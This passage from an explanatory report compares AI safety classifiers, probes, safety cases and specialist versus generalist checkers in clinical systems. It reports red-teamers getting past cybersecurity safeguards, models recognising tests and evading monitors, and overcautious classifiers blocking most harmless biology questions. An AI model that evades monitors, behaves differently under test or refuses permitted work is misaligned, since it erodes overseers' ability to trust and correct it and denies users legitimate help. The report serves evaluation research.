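| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figures are higher than the separate ones, so a case probably counts as caught if either check flags it. If the two checks missed cases independently, together they would catch 98.7% of cases in biology and 94.9% in cybersecurity. The actual figures are lower, and in cybersecurity the second check adds less than one percentage point, so the two checks seem to miss many of the same cases.

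OpenAI gives no false alarm rate with these results. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, measured both kinds of error for the model and its safeguards together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes those measurements. The last three rows below apply SecureBio's results to an invented set of 10,000 biology requests, 1% of them harmful.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
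|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |
| Harmful requests refused (of 100) | 66 | 83 |
| Harmless requests refused (of 9,900) | 99 | 465 |
| Share of refusals that are right | 40% | 15% |

Astra refuses 17 more harmful requests but also 366 more harmless ones, or about 22 for each extra harmful one. That is worthwhile if the harmful requests could help someone build a weapon, but not if the answers are in any textbook. SecureBio also counted a reply as a refusal if a panel of models judged that it didn't really answer the question.

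Anthropic instead publishes the share of real traffic that its system flags, rightly or wrongly. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues built flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor, so it wrongly flags at most about one exchange in 2,000. A low flag rate doesn't show that the system catches harmful requests, because a classifier that flagged nothing would have an even lower one. The evidence that it catches them comes from testers who spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past it. None found a single method that drew out fully detailed answers to all eight test questions.

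### Does a hazard need its own classifier?

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared classifiers trained for one hazard with general models. They trained small classifiers called probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe uses the internal numbers that the chatbot already computes when it processes a request, so running it takes almost no extra computation. The general models were three Gemini 2.5 models, now old, instructed to look for the same kind of request.

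The best probes did about as well as the two stronger Gemini models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Giving the general models eight other sets of instructions didn't improve their results much.

Combining the probe with a general model produced fewer errors than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. The probe decided the cases where its score was very high or very low, and the general model decided the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total. The two probably complement each other because probes trained on short requests do badly on long ones, while general models handle unfamiliar input better. The probe's main advantage here was its lower price.

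All the validators in this study looked for one hazard, so the study compares training with instructions. It doesn't show how well a general moderation model, which screens for many hazards from hate speech to self-harm, would detect cyberattacks.

General models can also refuse to do the checking. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which general models had to screen 100 stand-ins for toxin sequences and 100 harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to judge 71 of the toxin stand-ins and 18 of the harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 57 toxin stand-ins and 37 harmless sequences, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. Excluding refusals would leave only 29 toxin stand-ins for measuring Opus's sensitivity. Counting refusals as flags would put its sensitivity at 71% or higher, even though it didn't judge those 71 stand-ins.

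A specialist classifier, built for one hazard, still needs good rules. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its biology classifier had such broad rules that it did little more than detect the topic. It blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the rules with advice from experts, described harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. The number of blocked biology questions fell by about 85%.

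Anthropic uses captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, to show why a request's topic isn't enough to judge whether it is harmful. Scientists developed the drug by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A validator that looks only for toxins would flag this work, while one with knowledge of pharmacology might recognise it as drug research. The new classifier still blocks professional toxicology because Anthropic considers the subject too easy to misuse. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it doesn't report the classifier's sensitivity, so the 85% fall alone can't show that the classifier became more accurate.

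Developers also lose customers because of false alarms. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a routing company says his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic nevertheless chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1, and says its classifiers will keep blocking some harmless requests.

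### A doctor, an ethicist and a lawyer

An answer can be acceptable in one domain and not in another. In a Japanese dataset, a patient asked whether stomach pain and a poor appetite might mean cancer. The chatbot advised seeing a doctor and said that gastritis, an ulcer or irritable bowel syndrome could also be the cause. Experts marked the answer as a legal risk because it suggested possible diseases from symptoms. A general reviewer would probably have considered the answer careful and missed that risk.

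Tamayo, Nishiyama and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation*, built a system to find medical, ethical and legal risks in such answers. All its agents used GPT-4o, and it worked in four steps:

1. GPT-4o read the patient's question and chose a specialist role for each domain, such as a neurologist for the medical one. It wrote a short definition of each role and named a source, all from memory, so some of this may be wrong.
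2. One agent, told that it was an expert in all three domains, gave a yes-or-no verdict on each risk.
3. Three agents with the specialist roles reviewed those verdicts. In the full version, they also received passages from 148 documents, including Wikipedia articles and translated Japanese laws.
4. A final agent read both sets of verdicts and the specialists' reasons, then decided. It took no vote and did not see the documents.

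The researchers compared the results with experts' labels on 126 answers. Their published averages imply that 51 of these were medically risky and 75 were not.

| | Risky answers caught (of 51) | Sound answers flagged (of 75) | Medical mistakes | All three domains right (of 126) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without roles or documents | 40 | 30 | 41 | 79 |
| With roles and documents | 47 | 37 | 41 | 76 |

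The roles and documents led the system to flag more answers as medically risky but did not reduce its total number of mistakes. It caught seven more risky answers but also wrongly flagged seven more sound ones. That trade-off may be good for patients, but a lower threshold for flagging might have had the same effect.

The ethical verdicts improved, and most of the gain came from the documents. With the documents but not the roles, the system still got 76 answers right in all three domains. The roles improved results on legal risks but slightly worsened them on medical risks. Their effect without documents is unclear, because two versions without documents got 69 and 37 answers fully right even though the paper lists the same components for both.

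### The claim that a whole system is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. In a safety case for a chatbot, the developer might argue that releasing it will not lead to a catastrophe because the model refuses dangerous requests, monitors catch most of what gets through, and the developer bans people who keep trying. The developer needs evidence for each of these claims and has to explain why the three safeguards together are enough.

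OpenAI wrote an internal report of this kind on the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. Its Safety Advisory Group used the report to make a recommendation, and the company's leaders then decided the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI published only a summary because the details could help attackers. OpenAI therefore judged its own claim, and outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

A language model could review such an argument by checking that every claim has evidence, that the numbers match their sources and that no two parts conflict. The sensitivities given earlier don't show how well a model would do this, because they are for judging a single reply, which is a different task. Deciding whether a test measures what the claim is about is harder and often takes knowledge of the domain.

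In one of OpenAI's retired biology tests, for example, the model had to design DNA sequences that certain proteins would bind to. OpenAI would have been concerned if the model had beaten a standard design program 90% of the time, and Astra did so 11.27% of the time. A general reviewer might take this as good evidence that Astra lacks a dangerous skill, but a biologist would ask how the sequences were tested. Another AI model had predicted the binding, and no laboratory had checked it. Astra could therefore have scored high by copying that model's mistakes, or scored low despite producing designs that would work in reality. OpenAI retired the test partly for this reason.

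Experts can also see when a high score makes the danger look greater than it is. Astra produced the first answer to receive full marks on one of SecureBio's tests, but expert reviewers doubted that it would be reliable in practice.

### Why one test is never enough

Some failures are too rare for a test to find. OpenAI compared its models on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a test of that size found no failures, it would show only, with 95% confidence, that they happen in fewer than about one task in 18,000. That rate would allow about 55 failures a day across a million daily tasks. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tasks without a failure, all of them typical of real use.

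Attackers look for weak points and try again, so their attempts are not a random sample. The UK's AI Security Institute found ways past GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours, although its testers could see more of the system than an ordinary attacker could. OpenAI fixed the specific problems, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. For Astra, four private testing firms found no serious way past the safeguards, while OpenAI's own searches found several. Citing only the four firms would have made the safety case look stronger than it should.

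Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may notice tests less often, or it may mention them less. OpenAI warns that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

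One result can also change how another should be interpreted. OpenAI reports that Astra misbehaves less than its predecessor, but also that it is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when told to. A monitor could therefore flag Astra less often because it behaves better or because it hides misbehaviour better. A reviewer who saw only the flags could not tell which, so a safety case that relies on them also needs evidence that the monitor would have detected hidden misbehaviour.

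## What happened when specialist checkers were tried in clinical decision support?

Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician or patient about a particular case. Many developers have built specialist agents into such software, and they usually report that it beats a single model working alone. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from specialization, because almost any second review can catch some errors. Suppose a single model gets 70 of 100 cases right, a generalist reviewer raises this to 78, and a specialist reviewer instead raises it to 80. A study that tests only the single model and the specialist will report a ten-point gain from specialists, although a generalist would have gained eight of those points.

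Researchers have tried specialist agents on published case reports, on old hospital records, with doctors and, in a few cases, with live patients. They usually haven't compared these agents with a generalist reviewer.

### Seven agents for dangerous headaches

Most headaches are harmless, but a few come from bleeding, infection or raised pressure inside the skull. Doctors look for warning signs called red flags, such as a stiff neck or a headache that becomes severe very suddenly. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis*, built a system with seven specialist agents, one for each red flag.

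A dispatcher model reads the description of the patient and chooses which agents to call. Each agent judges one claim, such as "this patient has a stiff neck from irritation around the brain", and answers yes or no with a reason. All the agents run on the same general model and differ only in their instructions. Small models sometimes chose an agent but failed to call it, so an ordinary program calls any agent the dispatcher missed. The system collects the verdicts for a doctor to act on, though no doctor used it in the study.

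The researchers tested five small open models on 90 published cases. They varied whether one model or seven agents assessed each case, and whether the instructions contained a bare question or criteria from clinical guidelines. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a system finds most of the true red flags and raises few wrong ones.

| Model | One model, bare question | One model, guideline criteria | Agents, bare question | Agents, guideline criteria |
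|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-30b | 0.542 | 0.495 | 0.563 | 0.605 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.474 | 0.459 | 0.469 | 0.568 |
| Qwen-14b | 0.568 | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.603 |
| Qwen-8b | 0.557 | 0.520 | 0.376 | 0.594 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.530 | 0.508 | 0.408 | 0.519 |
| Average | 0.534 | 0.508 | 0.469 | 0.578 |

Splitting the work among agents lowered the average score when the agents had only the question, and so did giving the guideline criteria to a single model. Doing both raised the average score by 0.044. Wu and colleagues state in their abstract that the combination did best across models, but with Llama, a single model given only the question did slightly better.

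A likely explanation is that small models perform worse when given seven sets of criteria at once than when each agent gets only the set it needs. That is a reason to keep instructions short and relevant. The result doesn't show that the dispatcher helps, because the researchers did not compare their system with one that runs all seven agents on every case.

The best version found about 80% of the true red flags, and about 60% of the flags it raised were right. Every patient in the test had a dangerous kind of headache, so the results don't show how often the system would raise an alarm over an ordinary headache, which primary care doctors see far more often. The researchers consider the system too inaccurate for clinical use.

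### Specialists that prescribe and a checker that removes drugs

In the headache system, the specialists do all the judging. *SafeRx-Agent* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the specialists from the safety check, which makes it easier to see what each contributes. It reads the records of intensive-care patients and predicts which drugs doctors prescribed.

The patient's diagnosis codes determine which specialist agents take part, and an agent for general supportive care is always included. Each agent proposes drugs. A critic with the patient's full record then merges the proposals and removes drugs that the record doesn't support. Finally, a safety checker looks up the remaining drugs in tables of interactions and contraindications, and a model decides whether to keep or remove each flagged drug.

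The researchers compared the specialists with a single generalist agent on the same four models. Before the safety check, the specialists matched the doctors' prescriptions better with every model, by 0.025 to 0.057 in F1. This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two approaches inside a clinical system. But the specialists made 8.4 model calls per case and the generalist made three, so some of the gain may come from making more attempts, as with MedRoute.

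The critic was also useful. In tests with Gemma3-27B, one of the four models, it cut the number of proposed drugs that doctors had not prescribed from 9.51 to 6.01 per case, and removed only 0.46 that they had prescribed. Of the drugs it removed, 96.2% had been proposed by only one specialist. Removing such drugs worked well on these records, but it would be risky where only one specialist is likely to propose the right drug.

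The specialists did not make the prescriptions safer. The table shows the share of cases with at least one listed drug interaction.

| Model | One generalist | Specialists | Specialists and safety checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 49.0% | 53.4% | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.5% | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.0% | 52.6% | 35.9% |
| Gemma3-27B | 66.2% | 66.8% | 37.0% |

With all four models, the specialists proposed more interacting drugs than the generalist, and the safety checker reduced the number. But the safety score was based on the same tables the checker uses, so the checker was bound to do well. Doctors' prescriptions contained a listed interaction in 30.1% of cases, which suggests that many of these interactions are acceptable in practice. The checker also made the proposed drugs match doctors' prescriptions slightly less closely for every model.

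Wang and colleagues did not combine the single generalist with the safety checker. That combination might have been nearly as safe as the full system, because the tables do not depend on which agent proposed the drugs.

### A trained classifier for emergency triage

*TriAgent* (2026) describes a system for emergency patients whose medical records are unavailable. A dispatcher model reads the patient's account and chooses among modules that rate urgency, find similar past cases, draft a treatment plan, and check for drug interactions and allergies. A critic reviews the plan, partly with a model from a different family. Critical cases are supposed to skip most of these steps and go to an emergency path. A clinician would make the final decision, but the evaluation used past cases.

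The researchers tested the system on 1,000 real emergency visits. They rewrote each record as a fragmentary first-person account, without the diagnosis or exact vital signs, and used the triage nurse's rating as the right answer. The system recognised 85.0% of the critical patients. A single language model recognised at most 14.7%, even when given similar past cases.

The gain is large, but the dispatcher probably contributed little to it. The module that rates urgency contains a conventional classifier trained on 415,423 other emergency visits. The classifier sets the rating, and the language model supplies only some of the classifier's input. The single model got the same vital signs and detailed triage rules, but it had no such training. The researchers attribute the gap to the system's architecture, but they did not report how well the classifier performs without the other agents.

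The result supports specialisation through training, at least for a task with hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. It is much weaker evidence about routing claims among language models. The figures also suggest a routing problem. The system rated about 284 critical patients correctly, but only 216 patients took the emergency path. If both figures come from the same run, at least 68 patients correctly rated as critical took the normal path, which had a median time of 186 seconds, compared with 64 seconds for the emergency path.

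The critic sent the plan back at least once in 38.2% of the cases with detailed logs. The system excluded at least one action on safety grounds in 20% of the cases where the critic did this and in 11% of the rest. This doesn't prove that the critic made plans safer, because a dubious plan is more likely both to be sent back and to contain an action worth excluding.

One physician also reviewed 20 cases and found 12 of the outputs acceptable. The developers fixed the faults the physician identified, and all 20 outputs were acceptable on a second review of the same cases. Because the fixes were based on these cases, the second review doesn't show how well the system would do on new ones.

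### A stroke system without specialist checkers

Doctors treating a stroke caused by a blocked artery must quickly decide whether to dissolve the clot, remove it or give standard drug treatment. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to recommend one of these treatments or conclude that the patient has not had this kind of stroke.

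The system has three agents. The first summarises the case, the second takes the model through four diagnostic steps based on guidelines, and the third limits the answer to the four options. None of them is a specialist checker, and there is no routing because every case goes through the same sequence.

The researchers compared six models with and without this structure, mainly on real cases from two Chinese hospitals. They counted the answers with at least one hallucination and those with at least one omission.

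| | Single model | Three-agent system |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a hallucination | 33.6% | 20.6% |
| Answers with an omission | 38.5% | 24.5% |
| Right treatment, DeepSeek-R1 | 68.5% | 83.0% |
| Right treatment, GPT-OSS-120B | 72.4% | 82.5% |
| Right treatment, GPT-OSS-20B | 46.4% | 54.1% |

These substantial gains came without any second opinion. When the researchers changed parts of the system separately, the short diagnostic steps raised treatment accuracy by 6.3 percentage points on average, the fixed options by 3.8 and the summary by only 0.6. But the fixed options lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on a different task, identifying the cause of the stroke. An automated grader also had to interpret the single models' free-text answers and may have marked some ambiguous ones wrong.

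The improvement in the study came from a better form to fill in, not from a team of specialists. A reader who saw only the headline figures and the word "multi-agent" could easily credit the specialists.

Yan and colleagues then tested the system with 12 doctors and 161 new patients. The doctors made the treatment decisions, either with the AI's recommendation and reasoning or with the case materials alone. Their choices matched the hospital team's final decision, which was counted as the right answer, 88.6% of the time with the AI and 73.1% without it. Junior doctors who were not stroke specialists improved most, from 60.0% to 84.6%, while the experts' gain was not statistically significant.

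The size of this experiment is unclear. Yan and colleagues write that a single doctor judged each case, which would mean 161 decisions, but their margin of error is far too narrow for that and would fit roughly 2,000. Every doctor who had AI help got the same kind, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the three agents from that of consulting any good model.

### NOHARM: advice that leaves things out

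*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more general test of medical advice. The test starts with 100 real cases, across ten specialties, in which a primary care doctor at Stanford wrote to a specialist for help. Doctors then wrote ten variants of each case by changing details that should not affect the advice.

Across all the cases, the researchers listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take. Three doctors independently rated how appropriate each action was and how much harm would follow from taking it wrongly or leaving it out. An AI judge then compares a model's free-text advice with these ratings. In the overall score, one severe harm counts as much as 24 mild ones.

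In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of the drug nivolumab. Her next dose was due in two weeks, and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised holding the dose, involving her cancer doctor and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction. The researchers present this as the weaker answer.

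The main comparison in the study's July 2026 revision includes 20 recent models and four clinical tools that retrieve medical literature. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an essential test. A validator that splits advice into claims and checks each one can't flag an action the advice never mentions, so even if it judged every claim perfectly, it would catch fewer than one in five of these severe errors. To catch the rest, it would have to work out what good advice should contain, or at least check whether anything is missing.

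Being cautious about recommendations doesn't solve this problem. In the first version of the study, from December 2025, moderately cautious models were safer than both those that recommended almost everything and those that made few doubtful recommendations. The latter were less safe because they also left out necessary actions.

The four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error, and as a group they beat the four leading general models. They also lost less accuracy when the wording of a case changed. Some of their advantage may come from developers having already tuned them to give complete answers, since an instruction to be complete raised the general models' scores but lowered those of the clinical tools. The clinical tools still led after the instruction. The comparison tested how well the systems gave advice, not how well they checked someone else's.

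### Advisors and Guardians

NOHARM also tested whether models can correct each other. In the December 2025 version, one model, called the Advisor, wrote a plan, and one or two others, called Guardians, revised it in turn. Each Guardian received all the earlier models' inputs and outputs. There was no router, and the last model's version became the final plan.

The researchers measured how varied each team was by averaging its number of different models and its number of different companies. A team with one model in all three roles scored 1, and a team with three models from three companies scored 3. More varied teams did better. The best team combined an open model, a commercial model and a medical retrieval tool.

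The December version of the study covered 31 models and reported an 8.0-point gain for varied teams over single models. Both figures come only from that version. The gain can't be credited to the retrieval tool, because the teams also had extra rounds of review and a mixture of models, and only some included a medical tool. The best team was the highest scorer among many combinations, so luck probably contributed to its lead.

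The July 2026 revision drops the names Advisor and Guardian and makes a cleaner comparison. It tests leading general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in three arrangements: a model reviews its own plan, a second model reviews the first model's plan, or one model merges several independent plans. When the final reviewer and team size were held constant, working from other models' plans beat self-review by 2.6 points on average. The choice of model for the final revision mattered more than whether that model was reviewing its own work.

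The earlier 8.0-point difference was between a varied team and no review at all, while the 2.6-point difference was between two kinds of review. It is not surprising that the second is smaller, although the scoring also changed between versions. The 2.6 points are the best estimate here of what a different reviewer adds, but all the reviewers in that test were generalists, so the study doesn't show whether a medical specialist of similar ability would add more.

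### What 101 doctors did with the advice

The July revision also includes a randomised study of 101 generalist doctors in the United States. Each doctor wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases. For two cases they could use ordinary references but no AI, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. The doctor always decided what went into the plan.

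Doctors scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than without it. Some never opened the chat, and the gap was larger when cases where doctors used AI were compared with cases where they did not. This comparison is less reliable because doctors may have used AI for particular kinds of cases, and those who used it may differ from those who didn't.

Even with a chatbot's help, the doctors scored below the leading models working alone. They sent the chatbot an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left out good recommendations it had made. The researchers calculated that if the doctors had added everything the chatbot recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors and the chatbot as they had used it.

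A hospital that installs a better validator may therefore see little benefit if the person making the final decision discards its best suggestions. The study can't show whether doctors would have taken a specialist tool more seriously, because GPT-5.4 is a generalist and the doctors who used clinical products in the unrestricted condition had chosen them themselves.

### A transplant assistant that must refuse

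Patients already use some specialist systems. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Analysis of Organ Transplantation-Specific Agent Based on Large Language Model*, studied an assistant for organ transplant recipients at a hospital in Wuhan. Its developers trained a general model further on transplant medicine and gave it access to guidelines and more than ten years of the hospital's follow-up data.

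The assistant has two mandatory blocks. If a patient reports a possible emergency, such as a temperature above 38.5 °C, black stools or sudden chest pain, it stops the conversation and directs the patient to urgent care. If a patient asks about changing the dose of an anti-rejection drug or combining it with another drug, the assistant must refer the patient to a doctor or pharmacist instead of answering. In every other case, the patient decides what to do with the advice.

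The second block is a specialist rule, but it takes very little specialist judgement because it stops the system from making a judgement. A hospital could add the same rule to a general chatbot. The rule depends on recognising the topic. Grapefruit can raise blood levels of the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus, but a patient who asks whether grapefruit is healthy seems to be asking about diet. Questions about diet and lifestyle made up 41.5% of the assistant's conversations, so it would be worth testing whether the block catches questions like this.

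Referring patients to a doctor also has a drawback. Of the 1,288 conversations with the assistant between June and December 2025, 694 took place between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m., when a doctor is hard to reach. If a patient has missed a dose at midnight, a refusal may be the safest answer an AI can give, but the patient still won't know what to do.

The study doesn't show whether the assistant's advice was right. Zeng and colleagues compared the assistant with the hospital's general one, which mostly books appointments and answers questions about opening hours and bills. The two do different jobs for different people, so comparing them doesn't show whether specialists or generalists are better judges of medical claims. The researchers also give no figures for how often the blocks worked, failed or stopped a harmless conversation.

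The reported results of their survey of 152 users are inconsistent. The abstract reports that 63.8% were satisfied, but the body of the paper gives that figure as the share who said the assistant had influenced whether they went to hospital. The body reports that 15.8% felt no need to go after using it, while the accompanying table gives 25.0%. These patients matter most for safety, and nobody checked whether they were right to stay at home.

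### Thirty specialists on a phone call

Hippocratic AI, an American company, has tried specialist checkers on a much larger scale. Its system, Polaris, calls patients to ask about symptoms, go over medicines and book appointments. The original paper, *Polaris* (2024), describes a main model that leads the conversation and specialist models that give the main model information, such as how to interpret a laboratory result. In the paper's evaluation, Polaris performed nearly as well as human nurses overall and better on some measures.

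*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth version, which the company has used in more than 10 million patient calls. More than 30 specialist models now work alongside the main one. If a patient with kidney disease mentions taking ibuprofen, which can damage the kidneys, one specialist identifies the drug, another checks whether people with that condition should avoid it, and a third can decide that a human needs to take over. Some specialists guide the main model as it talks, while others make the system pause before a sensitive action. Ordinary software checks also confirm, for example, that an appointment is in the calendar.

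The company published error rates for GPT-4o, for its own main model alone and for the full system.

| Task | GPT-4o | Main model alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results and vital signs | 18.0% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| Medications | 10.9% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Handing over to a human | 15.0% | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| Booking appointments | 23.1% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Recognising medical speech | 12.8% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
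| Asking for clarification | 24.6% | 7.8% | 2.0% |

The middle two columns show that most of the improvement over GPT-4o on medications came from replacing it with the company's main model, so the comparison with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the specialists' effect. The specialists account for the drop from 3.1% to 0.01%.

That drop would be extraordinary, because the specialists would have to catch about 99.7% of the main model's medication errors without introducing any of their own. A rate of 0.01%, or one error in 10,000 answers, is also very hard to measure. If auditors overlooked one error in every 5,000 answers, the true rate would be three times the published one.

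The medication error rate of 0.01% is also hard to reconcile with the speech figures. The system misrecognises medical speech 7.3% of the time, and the specialists don't change that. If it transcribes the wrong drug name, a specialist may correctly check the wrong drug. Clarifying questions can catch some of these mistakes, but the system still gets clarification wrong 2.0% of the time. The figures could be consistent if most misheard words are unimportant, or if the auditors judged answers against the transcript rather than what the patient had said.

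Mukherjee and colleagues argue that no single model can be safe enough for healthcare, because long conversations strain its attention and nothing else catches its mistakes. Their figures are consistent with this argument, but it supports independent checks in general, which generalists could also provide. The comparison was only between no specialists and all of them, so it doesn't show whether a single general model with the same drug lists would have caught most of the same errors or very few. The error rates also don't show how often the specialists interrupted a conversation that was going well.

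### A generalist checker in Nairobi

AI Consult is a generalist checker in the same role. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built it with OpenAI on GPT-4o. It runs in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record, and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it finds. It does not route to specialists, and the clinician makes the decision.

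*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to doctors who reviewed a sample of the records. Hippocratic AI reports much larger reductions, but the results can't be compared directly because AI Consult advised people who could ignore it, on whatever problem a patient brought in, while the Polaris specialists check a model that the company controls, on a limited set of tasks.

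The trial shows that a second check can help even without a specialist checker. Specialist systems should therefore, at a minimum, be shown to do better than a general model in the same role. The trials differ in how close they come to showing this.

| System | Comparison | Why it can't isolate a specialist checker |
|---|---|---|
| Headache agents | One model for all red flags | The agents also got shorter instructions and more calls |
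| Prescribing agents | One generalist agent | The specialists proposed drugs and made more calls |
| Emergency triage | One model, with or without similar cases | Only the full system had a trained classifier |
| Stroke system | One model; doctors without AI | It had no specialist checkers |
| NOHARM, December 2025 | Single models | Extra reviews, mixed models and retrieval came together |
| NOHARM, July 2026 | Models reviewing their own plans | All the reviewers were generalists |
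| Transplant assistant | An appointment assistant | The two did different jobs |
| Polaris | The main model without specialists | There was no generalist second check |
| AI Consult | Clinicians without it | There was no specialist |

Hippocratic AI could make the missing comparison between its specialist checkers and a general model without calling another patient. It could give a strong general model a sample of past conversations, with the same drug lists and patient details the specialists had, and ask it to check the main model's answers. Clinicians who didn't know which checker had raised each flag could then count the errors caught and the false alarms. The company could repeat the test with several calls to the general model to see whether thirty specialists do better than one generalist given multiple attempts.

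## Why do specialist and generalist validators disagree?

Suppose a specialist validator flags the boy's amoxicillin dose and a generalist accepts it. The specialist may have knowledge that the generalist lacks, but it may also be using an old guideline, have a lower threshold for flagging, or give a different verdict if run again. Each cause needs a different response, so it helps to find the cause before deciding which verdict to believe.

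Eight causes cover most disagreements, and one disagreement can have several. Nobody seems to have counted the causes in a large set of disagreements between specialist and generalist validators. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons of general models, doctors, fact-checkers and drug databases.

### How much does a disagreement reveal?

Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4, a stronger model, recheck 906 of their cardiology validator's decisions, consisting of all 606 flags and 300 accepted claims. It received the same instructions and guideline passages as the validator. The two models agreed on 74.2% of the decisions. Cohen's kappa was 0.505, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

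The researchers had already audited the flags by hand. An internist then judged 100 of the accepted claims without seeing either model's verdict. In the table, "accepted" includes claims that GPT-5.4 labeled unverifiable.

| Original validator | GPT-5.4 | Claims that people checked | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Flagged | 383 | 234 (61%) |
| Flagged | Accepted | 223 | 50 (22%) |
| Accepted | Flagged | 11 | 3 (27%) |
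| Accepted | Accepted | 89 | 2 (2%) |

When the models disagreed, the claim was wrong roughly a quarter of the time, far more often than when both accepted it, so disagreement is a good reason to look closer. Agreement wasn't conclusive, since 39% of the claims that both models flagged were not real errors. These percentages are less reliable than they look, because the 606 flags came from only 160 distinct claims and the third row has just 11. Allowing for how rarely GPT-5.4 disputed an accepted claim, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 0.7% to 6.7%.

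Both models had the same evidence and instructions, so these disagreements must have come from how the models interpreted the text, or from chance.

### Random variation between runs

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same validator can flag a claim in one run and accept it in the next. Masimov and colleagues ran their system three times with each of four search setups. A single run flagged 35.6% to 41.2% of the 59 distinct errors that the audit confirmed, while three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. More than half of the errors that a setup caught were flagged in only one of its three runs. The system seems to have written a new answer for each run, so a run may have failed to flag some errors because its answer didn't contain them.

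If a validator flags a particular wrong claim 40% of the time, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. A specialist and a generalist that both flag it 40% of the time would disagree just as often, even with identical knowledge.

Changes in wording that shouldn't matter can have a similar effect. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six older general models to judge chatbot answers in areas such as financial advice, both in English and translated into five other languages. Claude Haiku 4.5's safety verdicts matched across the languages only 80% of the time.

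Running both validators several times on the same text shows how often each one flags the claim. A rate of four runs in ten, for example, is more informative than any single verdict.

### Different evidence

Two equally capable validators can reach opposite verdicts because they have different documents. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, language models that returned only a verdict scored 0.331 out of 1 when given a biomedical claim without evidence. Adding passages from a PubMed search raised the score to 0.343, while adding the dataset's reference evidence raised it to 0.648.

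The documents can also conflict. *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (2024) gives an example about ginkgo, a herbal supplement. A PubMed search returned a passage reporting a therapeutic effect, while a Wikipedia search returned a summary of reviews that found no evidence of benefit for several conditions.

The results of a validator that checks drug interactions depend heavily on which database its developers chose. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* found 1,684 possible interactions across three databases, and only 318 (18.9%) appeared in all three. The overlap was even smaller for herbal medicines. In *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions*, 104 of 120 herb–drug pairs appeared in only one of four databases.

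*Categorical Analysis of Database Consistency in Reporting Drug–Drug Interactions for Cardiovascular Diseases* compares Drugs.com and WebMD ratings for 19,652 drug pairs. Among the roughly 5,900 pairs that at least one database listed as interacting, the ratings matched only 24% of the time. Agreement across all the pairs was much higher, at 77.2%, but in 90.6% of those matches neither database listed an interaction.

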